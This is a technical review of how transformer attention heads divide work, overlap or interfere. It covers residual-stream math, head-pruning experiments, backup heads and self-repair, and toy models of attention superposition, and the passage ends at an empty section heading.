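# Division of Labor Among Attention Heads: Specialization, Redundancy and Interference

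## What attention heads compute and how they can interfere

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, that carry information from one position in a text to another. Each layer has several heads, often a dozen or more, which run in parallel on the same input, and the layer adds up their outputs. The architecture doesn't assign a function to any head, so after training, two heads in the same layer may do different things, do much the same thing, or write signals that are hard for a later layer to separate. This matters most to interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behavior from its parts, because a head is a good unit of explanation only if it has some function of its own.

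### From tokens to a sum over heads

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector of $D$ numbers, which begins the token's residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Transformers usually alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers, also called MLPs. The feed-forward layers process each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

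*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and defined what an attention head computes. A head multiplies each token's vector, of width $D$, by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each of a smaller width $d$. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can attend to (in a language model, the token itself and those before it) and divides by $\sqrt{d}$. Softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head then averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix maps the average back to width $D$.

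Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate. The dot product of two random vectors with $d$ independent components of unit variance has variance $d$, and very large scores would push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

Stack the tokens' vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, and number the heads from 1 to $H$. The layer computes

$$\text{Attn}(X)=\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^h X\, W_V^h W_O^h, \qquad A^h=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q^h)(XW_K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

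and adds the result to $X$. The matrix $A^h$ is the head's attention pattern, with one row of weights for each token. (Real models also normalize the stream, a step omitted here.) Vaswani and colleagues wrote the layer differently: they joined the heads' results end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, cutting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the sum above. No head has access to what the other heads of its layer compute. Their outputs meet only in the sum.

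A single head has only one set of weights per token, so if a token needs the tense of one word and the identity of another, the head has to average the two values. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as their reason for using several heads. Their base model had eight heads of width 64 in a stream of width 512, which together took about as much computation as one full-width head.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

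The query and key matrices affect the output only through the product $W_{QK}^h=W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top$, and the value and output matrices only through $W_{OV}^h=W_V^h W_O^h$. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit, which determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what it then writes. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the rest of the layer is linear in its input.

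In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the two circuits together implement skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token jointly predict the next one. Elhage and colleagues read these directly off the weights of small models and found a characteristic error. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" promote both "mind" and "bay". The same head must then also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is about the simplest case in which dividing the work between heads helps. A second head would remove the error, because one head could attend from "in" and write "mind" while the other attended from "at" and wrote "bay".

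Heads in successive layers can together do more than a single head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so that after "Dursley" has appeared once, the fragment "D" is enough to predict "urs". In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer models, a first-layer head writes into each token's stream which token came just before it. The induction head's keys read that information and its query matches them against the current token, so it attends to the position just after the earlier occurrence. What one head writes can therefore change where a later head attends, and stray signals in the stream can misdirect attention as well as corrupt the copied content.

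### When two heads amount to one

Suppose two heads of a layer have the same attention pattern $A$. Their joint contribution is

$$AXW_{OV}^1 + AXW_{OV}^2 = AX\,(W_{OV}^1+W_{OV}^2),$$

which is the output of a single head with that pattern and a summed OV matrix. A head of width $d$ has an OV matrix of rank at most $d$, meaning that it can carry at most $d$ independent numbers from one token to another. The merged head has rank up to $2d$. So two heads with equal patterns form one wider head, and having them as separate heads makes a difference only where their patterns differ.

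The identity also works in reverse. One head can be split into two with the same QK circuit, one carrying a share $\alpha$ of the OV matrix and the other a share $1-\alpha$, without changing the layer's output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact. A head's value vector is far narrower than the residual stream, which limits how much information the head can move. Elhage and colleagues report that a trained model will sometimes dedicate an additional head to the same attention pattern to move more.

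Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved a converse. If the QK matrices of a set of heads are all different, and the heads' outputs sum to zero for every possible input, then all their OV matrices are zero. No such head can exactly cancel or replace the others. Tran and colleagues interpret this to mean that each head plays a unique role, which is too strong for trained models. The theorem covers all real-valued inputs of any length, while a trained model receives only the streams that text produces. Two heads with different QK matrices may attend to the same tokens in almost all text, in which case one is nearly redundant.

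### Three meanings of division of labor

People who say that heads divide the work can mean that the heads attend on different inputs, that they read or write in nearly orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, or that they serve different functions. People often take evidence for one as evidence for another, but each requires a separate measurement.

Attention is the easiest to observe, but it is also easy to measure badly. Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, scored how much the heads of a translation model differed in the positions they attended to. The score was 0.007, where higher values mean more disagreement and the maximum is 1, and they concluded that almost all heads attend to the same positions. Their score multiplies attention matrices cell by cell, sums over the whole sentence without adjusting for its length, and includes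 each head paired with itself. For eight heads and a 25-token sentence, the score is about 0.04 if, at every position, each head puts all its weight on a single token that no other head attends to. It rises to 0.37 if all eight heads spread their weight evenly over the sentence, even though their patterns are then identical. The reported 0.007 is therefore weak evidence that the heads attend to the same positions.

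A better comparison treats two heads' attention weights for the same token as probability distributions and takes half the sum of their absolute differences. The result is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with no token in common. This measure still needs a correction for idle heads. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token when they find no match, and the value vector there is small. Two heads that attend only to the first token have identical patterns but write almost nothing, so Elhage and colleagues scale each attention weight by the length of the value vector it multiplies.

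For subspaces, let the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be orthonormal bases of the $k$-dimensional sets of directions along which two heads write. Their overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(Q_1,Q_2)=\tfrac{1}{k}\,\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, preferred this measure to several alternatives in a different setting, partly because its expected value for random subspaces is simply $k/D$. One can compute it for reading directions too. The comparison has to take place in the residual stream. Li and colleagues instead took cosines between the heads' value vectors, and each head has its own arbitrary coordinates for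 those: any invertible change to $W_V^h$ disappears from the output if $W_O^h$ changes to compensate. The cosines can move while the layer's behavior stays the same. The overlap has a weakness of its own, which is that it counts a direction the head hardly uses as fully as one it uses all the time.

Identifying a head's function requires an intervention, usually removing the head and seeing which behavior suffers. *Causal Head Gating* learns an adjustable gate on every head from ordinary next-token prediction, then sorts heads by whether they facilitate a task, interfere with it or are irrelevant to it. Such labels need careful interpretation. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) considers heads that pass three checks: removing them damages a behavior, their activations encode the relevant information, and restoring the heads repairs the damage. Such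 heads can still fail a stricter test of whether the computation transfers.

Two heads can share one of these three properties and differ in another. Heads with the same attention pattern may write to orthogonal subspaces, as when a model uses a second head for extra bandwidth. Heads that attend to different tokens may write along the same direction, because both tokens are evidence for the same next word. Orthogonal outputs do not imply separate functions either. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that several heads can share one computation, and that the regularity is then visible only in the sum of their outputs in the residual stream.

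### Interference in a shared stream

Let one head write a signal of strength $a$ along a unit vector $u$, and let another write strength $b$ along a unit vector $v$, where the cosine between the two directions is $c$. The stream receives $au+bv$. A later layer that reads along $u$ obtains

$$u\cdot(au+bv)=a+cb.$$

The reading of the first signal also includes $c$ times the second. With $a=1$, $b=5$ and $c=0.1$, the reading is 1.5, an error of half the true signal, even though the two directions are only six degrees short of perpendicular. The extra term reinforces the reading if the two heads carry the same message, but it is interference when the signals are about different things.

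With only two signals, a later layer can avoid the error by reading along $(u-cv)/(1-c^2)$. That vector has a dot product of 1 with $u$ and 0 with $v$, so the reading is exactly $a$. However, its length is $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, about 2.3 when $c=0.9$, and it amplifies any other noise in the stream in proportion. The same method works for more signals as long as their directions are linearly independent, which limits it to $D$ signals in a space of $D$ dimensions.

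In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the heads of one layer have just enough room to avoid overlapping. Each layer has 12 heads of width 64, and the residual stream has 768 dimensions, exactly 12 times 64. Each head could therefore use its own 64-dimensional subspace, and together they would fill the stream without overlap, but nothing forces this arrangement. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of 64/768, or about 0.08, which is the baseline for judging measured values. These small overlaps add up across a layer. If the subspaces are random, a direction in one head's subspace has, on average, one twelfth of its squared length in each of the other eleven, for a total of 11/12.

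All layers share the same stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads with a combined 9,216 output dimensions write into a 768-dimensional stream, along with the initial token vectors and the MLPs. If every head uses its full width, the average overlap over all pairs of heads cannot fall below 1/13, compared with 1/12 for random subspaces. Careful arrangement can reduce the overlap between particular pairs, but it can hardly lower the average below that of random subspaces. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons free space for later layers by reading a signal and writing its negative.

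Networks can also tolerate some overlap. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, which causes some interference. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a given word, that the network represents by a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features and then recover it. Given five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all were active often. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more of them, in non-perpendicular directions. Rarity helps because the error $cb$ arises only when the second signal is present, and a nonlinear step after the reading can remove small errors. A purely linear network never gained from storing more features than it had dimensions.

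Two heads that are active on different inputs can likewise write along overlapping directions with little interference, so heads can divide their work by input instead of by subspace. Attention superposition is the further hypothesis that there are more meaningful units of attention than heads, and that these units are spread across the heads.

### Interchangeable heads

An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads, with all their weights, only reorders the terms of the sum, and the model computes the same function. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives this one-line proof of the property, which is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 12 heads has 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent orderings. Head 5 in one training run therefore has no special relation to head 5 in another, and comparing runs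 requires matching the heads first. Theus and colleagues matched them by the distance between their QK and OV matrices. After also allowing for other symmetries of the network, they found low-loss paths between independently trained GPT-2 models. Separate runs evidently have more in common than their raw weights suggest, although such a path does not prove that the heads correspond one to one.

By this symmetry, the loss satisfies $L(\theta_1,\theta_2)=L(\theta_2,\theta_1)$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ hold all the weights of two heads. The two gradients are therefore equal whenever the two sets of weights are equal, so identical heads receive identical updates and stay identical throughout training. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, proved the corresponding result for neurons in feed-forward networks, for any choice of training examples at each step, and remarked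 that much of their theory would carry over to transformers. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) builds on the same fact. Drawing a different random batch at each step cannot separate exact copies, because both see the same batch. Only different random initial weights, or noise that affects the two heads differently, can make them differ. Randomly switching off parts of one head and not the other is an example of such noise.

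Batch noise can even work against separation. Chen and colleagues analyzed a single parameter whose zero point training cannot leave, comparable to the difference between two units that start out equal. Noise draws the parameter toward zero whenever

$$\mathcal{L}''(0)+\tfrac{1}{2}D''(0)>0,$$

where $\mathcal{L}''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss at zero and $D''(0)$ reflects how fast the gradient noise grows with distance from it ($D$ is here the noise strength, not the width of the stream). The curvature may be negative, so that the loss alone would push the units apart, and the noise can still win. Higher learning rates and smaller batches strengthen the pull. Chen and colleagues observed neurons collapsing into copies of one another in trained networks; their experiments did not concern attention heads. A small initial difference between heads may thus grow, as it does in one solvable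 retrieval task, or it may die out.

Symmetry breaking is the process by which heads that start out interchangeable take on different roles. If the initial weights of all heads come from the same distribution, chance alone determines which head in a layer becomes, for example, the induction head. The data and architecture may still determine which roles appear and how many heads share each one. Alternatively, chance may also affect the roles themselves, so that two runs on the same data end with different roles, or with heads whose weights differ in ways that don't correspond to any distinct feature of the data. How far can one predict specialization from the data and architecture before training?

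## Removing heads from trained models

A simple way to test whether a head has a function of its own is to remove it from a trained model and measure how much worse the model gets. If the heads in a layer divide the work, removing any one of them should hurt performance. Two groups tried this in 2019 and found that most removals did almost no harm. Newer studies report the same for much larger models. But a head can look useless for several unrelated reasons, only one of which is that another head does the same job.

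### The 2019 experiments

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, 2019) trained models to translate English into Russian, German or French. Each model had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The encoder had six layers of eight heads, 48 in all. To rank these heads, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score of the model's highest-scoring output word and works backward through the model, dividing the score among the units that contributed to it. In each layer, a few heads received much larger shares of this score than the others.

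Voita and colleagues identified roles for many of these heads. Each positional head put its largest weight on the same neighboring position, either the word before or the word after, at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads picked out a grammatically related word, such as the subject of a verb, clearly more often than a rule based on typical distance would. In every model, the top-ranked head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. In some cases, more than one head tracked the same grammatical relation.

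The training data seems to affect how well heads fill these roles. In a Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best head found a verb's subject 77% of the time, compared with 45% in a model trained on WMT, a standard translation benchmark. The distance rule scored 45% and 35% respectively. Subtitles contain far more first- and second-person subjects, and Voita and colleagues suggest that this variety makes the subject more important to the translation, though they did not test this.

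To remove heads, they multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1 and added a penalty for open gates:

$$\text{loss}=\text{translation loss}+\lambda\sum_h P(g_h\neq 0).$$

The gates vary randomly during training, and $P(g_h\neq 0)$ is the probability that gate $h$ is open. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Voita and colleagues started from a trained model and continued training the encoder with its gates. They froze the decoder so that the encoder heads' functions could not move there. Nearly all gates ended up fully open or fully closed.

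On the English-Russian WMT data, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model, which scored about 29.6. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. On subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. With 17 heads left in the subtitle model, every role was still present. With fewer, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track syntax as well. Voita and colleagues report that positional heads were among the most important, although Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the paper as finding them among the least important.

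In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set a head's output to zero in two trained models and tested them without retraining. One model translated English into French and had 16 heads in each of six encoder layers. The other was BERT, a language model with 144 heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing a single encoder head from the translation model changed its BLEU score by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for four of those the score rose. At their threshold of $p<0.01$, chance alone would produce about one such result in 96 tests.

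They also removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. BERT's accuracy did not change significantly for any layer. The translation model also did well for most layers, but reducing the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, through which the decoder reads the encoded source sentence, from sixteen heads to one lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points, from 36.05 to 22.49.

For removing many heads at once, Michel and colleagues needed a cheaper score than a separate test of every head. They put a multiplier $\xi_h$ on each head, equal to 1 in the intact model, and measured how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to it:

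$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|.$$

Taking the absolute value prevents a head's helpful effects on some inputs from canceling its harmful effects on others. With the lowest-scoring heads removed first, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% with no noticeable drop in performance. Removing more heads made performance fall sharply, even though almost every head had seemed dispensable when removed alone.

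Voita and colleagues removed a much larger share of the encoder's heads, 79%, but retraining let the remaining heads adapt. When they gated the decoder's heads as well, a model with 75 of its 144 heads matched the full model's BLEU. Retraining may not explain the whole gap, because the models, data and removal methods differ too. It also changes what the experiment measures, from how much the existing model relies on its heads to how few heads the task needs.

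Some heads that a trained model can do without may still have helped it learn. Voita and colleagues took the layouts of heads left by pruning and trained them from random initial weights. These models usually did worse than the pruned ones, by up to 0.5 BLEU. Michel and colleagues repeated their removals on a smaller German-English model after each pass through the training data. In the first two passes, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so no group of heads was especially dispensable. By the tenth, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its BLEU score. The difference between important and unimportant heads therefore developed during training.

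### Heads that attend to the first token

Softmax forces every head to attend somewhere, and idle heads often attend mostly to the first token and write almost nothing, a pattern called an attention sink. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) trace much of the redundancy in recent language models to this pattern. They scored each head in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B by its average attention to the first token. They then removed heads one at a time and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing a high-scoring head hardly changed accuracy, while removing a low-scoring one sometimes did. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in the deeper layers, which earlier pruning studies had often found easiest to cut.

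Sok and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring heads together, without retraining. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 0.648 to 0.641 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.649 to 0.643 in Qwen3-4B. Accuracy fell much more on GSM8K, a set of school math problems for which the model writes out a solution. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.861 to 0.317, while the larger Gemma-3-12B fell only from 0.715 to 0.667. Perhaps the removed heads matter more for the kind of text found in a written solution, or perhaps small errors accumulate over a long answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but under both of them the removed heads were useful.

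Attending to a sink can also be a head's resting state. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, examined three induction heads in GPT-2 small that put 79–97% of their attention on the first token in ordinary text. Li then gave the model random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. On the copy, the heads moved 84–93% of their attention to the positions an induction head should read. Tested only on text without repetition, these heads would have seemed redundant.

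*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes the same switch in a one-layer model trained on an artificial task. The head copies information at certain trigger tokens and attends to the first token everywhere else. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) treats the attention sink as a learned way of doing nothing, which a head can use for some tokens and not for others. Attention to the first token is also an incomplete test of inactivity. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares several inactivity scores and finds that they identify different sets of heads.

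### Pruning for variety and for a benchmark

Ranking heads by their individual importance can keep two heads that do the same thing and discard the only head that does something else. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, tried to avoid this by grouping similar heads. They resized each head's attention maps to a fixed grid and recorded how the maps differed between the classes of a task, such as positive and negative reviews. They then clustered heads across the whole model by these differences, kept the head with the highest gradient score in each cluster, and fine-tuned what remained. With all 144 heads, BERT-base scored 53.6% on SST-5, a five-label sentiment task. It scored 52.7% with 48% of its heads and 51.0% with 18%.

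The advantage over other methods is smaller than it looks. Three competing methods fell below 40% accuracy at the heaviest pruning, but Livertovsky and colleagues ran two of the three without fine-tuning the models after pruning. The strongest competitor, Joint DSP, which trains the model's weights and the selection of heads together, reached 48.4%, compared with 51.0% for their method. Joint DSP was slightly ahead in one of the other comparisons.

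The selections overlap little, which is more informative about the division of labor. In one example, each method kept 69 of the 144 heads, and 36 of these were the same. Two random selections of that size would share 33 on average. When each method kept 26 heads, the two selections shared 11, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Quite different sets of heads can evidently support similar accuracy after fine-tuning. The clustering also compares only where heads attend, not what they output.

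Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, kept the weights of GPT-2-XL frozen and searched for heads they could switch off without raising the model's loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed 729 of 1,200 heads. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 heads at random instead raised it to 146.82.

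The pruned model also reproduced far fewer passages of its training data. Given 32 tokens of a passage, GPT-2-XL could continue it word for word for the next 32 tokens in 5,540 cases before pruning and 473 afterward, a drop of 91.5%. So the removed heads had helped the model reproduce training data, even though removing them improved perplexity.

It doesn't follow that these heads stored the passages. Exact reproduction is fragile: if each token independently had a 7.4% chance of coming out differently, fewer than 9% of 32-token passages would survive. Random removal left even fewer, 330, because it damaged the model so badly. (The paper prints the same counts for a random removal of only 558 heads, so at least one set is probably a mistake.)

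Similar caution applies to the gain in perplexity. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used separate articles for the search and the final test, but both sets came from WikiText-103, so choosing which of 1,200 heads to keep partly fits a general model to encyclopedia text. When they searched with LAMBADA instead, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they found a different and smaller set of removable heads, so whether a head is redundant depends on the text and the measure.

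### Why a removal can look harmless

Removing a head may have little measured effect because another head duplicates it, or because it is inactive on the test data, as Li's induction heads are on ordinary text. The head may also matter too rarely to change an average noticeably. Suppose it matters for one token in a thousand and lowers the loss there by 2. Removing it raises the average loss by 0.002, which would raise a perplexity of 10.08 to 10.10. Later parts of the model may also compensate for the missing head.

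*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) connects safe pruning to spare capacity. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that surplus heads in a solvable retrieval task attend to irrelevant tokens and add noise, which could explain why removing some heads helps.

Duplication is the hardest case for tests that remove one head at a time. Suppose two heads each add 4 to the score of the right next word, and the only rival word has a score of 0. If the right word leads by $m$, its probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$ and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

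| Heads present | Lead $m$ | Probability of right word | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| Either one | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

Removing either head alone raises the loss by 0.018 and leaves the model's top choice unchanged, so accuracy would not change. Removing both raises the loss by 0.693, about 19 times the sum of the two separate increases, and reduces the model to guessing. The separate increases are small because one head already brings the output probability close to 1, so the second can raise it very little.

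Gradient scores have the same problem. With both heads present, the sensitivity $I_h$ is about 0.0013 for each. Ranking the heads once by this score would put both near the bottom, so pruning by that ranking would remove both. If one recomputes the score after removing the first head, the remaining head's score is 0.072, more than fifty times as high.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known case of compensation comes from GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior to 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy it to the output. On average, the model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one.

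Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, and the lead fell by only 5%. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences about other people, because later parts of the model may depend on that average and setting the output to zero had given noisy results. Other heads then supplied the name, and they called the eight strongest of these backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight closely resembled the regular name movers. The other four behaved differently, and one of them seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

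Wang and colleagues guessed that the model had learned this from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that one attention layer compensates for the removal of another even in models trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates for the loss of a single head on general text. They compared how much the head directly adds to the score of the correct next token with how much that score falls when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete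 and varied widely from token to token.

Perhaps 30% of the compensation for a removed head happened without any other head or neuron changing its output. Before the final prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing that head shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains.

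Other compensation comes from two heads in GPT-2 small that oppose the name movers by lowering the score of the name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress, so the score recovers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to them and finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend the idea of opposition to self-repair in general. They varied an early signal gradually, from its normal strength ($\lambda=1$) through zero to a full reversal ($\lambda=-1$), and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$. It followed a straight line,

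$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

for most of the components they tested in four larger models. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component already opposes the signal in the intact model. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the right name's lead, a later head responds with −2, and all other heads add 2. The lead is 3. Without the name mover the later head's −2 disappears as well, and the lead is 2. The removal costs 1 although the name mover contributed 3, and no head has taken over its job.

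In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fit such a line, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence against backup heads that switch on only when other heads are removed, but weaker evidence against duplication, because a head that copies names less while the name movers are active would also have a negative slope. Their larger experiments also used a single task, judging statements true or false.

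### How far pruning reveals a division of labor

Removing a head is more informative when it makes the model perform badly, because then nothing else in the model fully replaces that head, at least when its output is swapped for a realistic one. In the last encoder-decoder layer of Michel and colleagues' translation model, several heads clearly do together what no single head can. But this result isn't enough to tell whether the heads divided the source sentences by content or shared one job that was too large for a single head.

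A harmless removal gives an upper bound on how many heads a task needs. To find out why it was harmless takes further tests, starting with removals in pairs. Let $L$ be the loss with only the listed heads present, and compute

$$\Delta=L(\{A\})+L(\{B\})-L(\{A,B\})-L(\varnothing).$$

For the two duplicates above, $\Delta$ is about −0.66. A positive value means that the heads help more together than separately. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, compute this quantity with different sets of other heads present. They tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in GPT-2's name task and could distinguish redundant backup heads from pairs that work together. One name mover helped in some subsets and did harm in others, so it had no single importance score. Testing every subset is impossible for a whole model, since the number of subsets doubles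 with each added head.

The pruning studies give mixed evidence on whether the data and architecture determine specialization. Voita and colleagues found a rare-word head in the first layer for all three target languages and in both kinds of text, which suggests that some roles are predictable. But roles could move to other heads during pruning, and different selection methods kept different heads but gave similar accuracy. The role itself may therefore be much more fixed than which head holds it or how many heads share it. Pruning one finished model cannot settle this, because it doesn't show what a second training run would have produced.

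## Toy models with more token patterns than heads

When researchers prune a language model, they have no list of the patterns its heads learned, so they can't easily tell whether two heads share a pattern. In a toy model the patterns are known, because researchers invent them and put them into artificial data. They then train the model with too few heads to give each pattern its own. The attention superposition hypothesis began with such experiments. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the hypothesis into two claims, that a meaningful unit of attention can extend over several heads and that a single head can contain several units.

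Attention superposition requires both claims to hold, and either can hold without the other. If a model devotes two heads to one large copying job, the unit is spread across heads, but neither head contains more than one unit. A head that does two unrelated jobs by itself contains two units, but neither is spread across heads.

### Patterns that share a source token

The hypothesis appeared in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal notes that Anthropic asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on sequences of random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. A skip-trigram, written [A] … [B] → [C], predicts token [C] from the current token [B] and an earlier token [A]. The models had trivial token embeddings, so the attention heads had to learn these patterns.

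The patterns all began with the same token, as in [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5]. One head's attention to [0] cannot produce both, for the same reason that a head promoting "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … in bay". Whether the head attends from [1] or from [2], it reads the same value vector at [0]. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* expresses the limitation as a factorization of the head's effect on a pattern [a] … [b] → [c]:

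$$f(a,b,c)=f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c).$$

The QK circuit supplies $f_1$ and the OV circuit supplies $f_2$. Neither factor links the current token $b$ to the prediction $c$.

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan at Anthropic found that when the data contained more token patterns than the model had heads, each pattern was spread over at least two heads. They saw this as an attention version of superposition and warned against interpreting heads in isolation. They did not yet understand the algorithm their models had learned.

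### Two heads that cancel each other

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) described an algorithm for the same task that needs only two heads. Head 0 always attends from the current token to itself and adds the prediction that would be right if [0] had appeared. Head 1 attends to [0] if it is present, and then writes nothing. If [0] is absent, head 1 attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of head 0's output. With an arbitrary strength of 8, the heads add the following to the scores of the next tokens:

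| Current token | [0] appeared earlier | Head 0 | Head 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | yes | +8 for [4] | 0 | +8 for [4] |
| [1] | no | +8 for [4] | −8 for [4] | 0 |
| [2] | yes | +8 for [5] | 0 | +8 for [5] |
| [2] | no | +8 for [5] | −8 for [5] | 0 |

With twelve possible tokens, a lead of 8 gives the correct token a probability of about 0.996. A sum of zero leaves all twelve equally likely, which is the correct prediction for random text.

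This seemingly roundabout algorithm is largely a consequence of softmax. Some head has to attend to the current token, because only that token distinguishes [4] from [5]. Attention weights add up to one, so when [0] appears it can only draw attention away from the current token. A single head that wrote the right prediction whenever it attended to the current token would therefore predict less strongly when [0] was present, which is the reverse of what the task requires. Making that head's output negative reverses this effect, and another head adds a constant that brings the total back to zero.

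In an ordinary language model, the current token's embedding also reaches the output directly through the residual stream, so learned embeddings could supply head 0's constant prediction. One head would then be enough. This task therefore needs a second head because of its trivial embeddings as well as how attention works.

Adding another pattern, such as [0] … [3] → [6], requires only another entry in each head's OV circuit, not another head. Anthropic reported that two heads can learn a large number of these patterns with zero loss. The May models had more patterns than heads, but they had enough heads for the task. Anthropic was therefore no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least if the term refers strictly to features as directions in activation space.

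Models trained on the task divided the patterns between the heads, rather than using one head to predict and the other to cancel. A possible explanation is that the heads can exchange roles on any one pattern without changing the function the model computes. For example, head 0 could predict at [1] and cancel at [2] while head 1 did the opposite. With $n$ patterns there are $2^n$ such arrangements, and one head does all the predicting in only two of them. If random initial weights determined the roles for each pattern independently, then with five patterns, one head would do all the predicting in about one training run in sixteen. Anthropic did not test this explanation.

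### Using combinations of heads as a code

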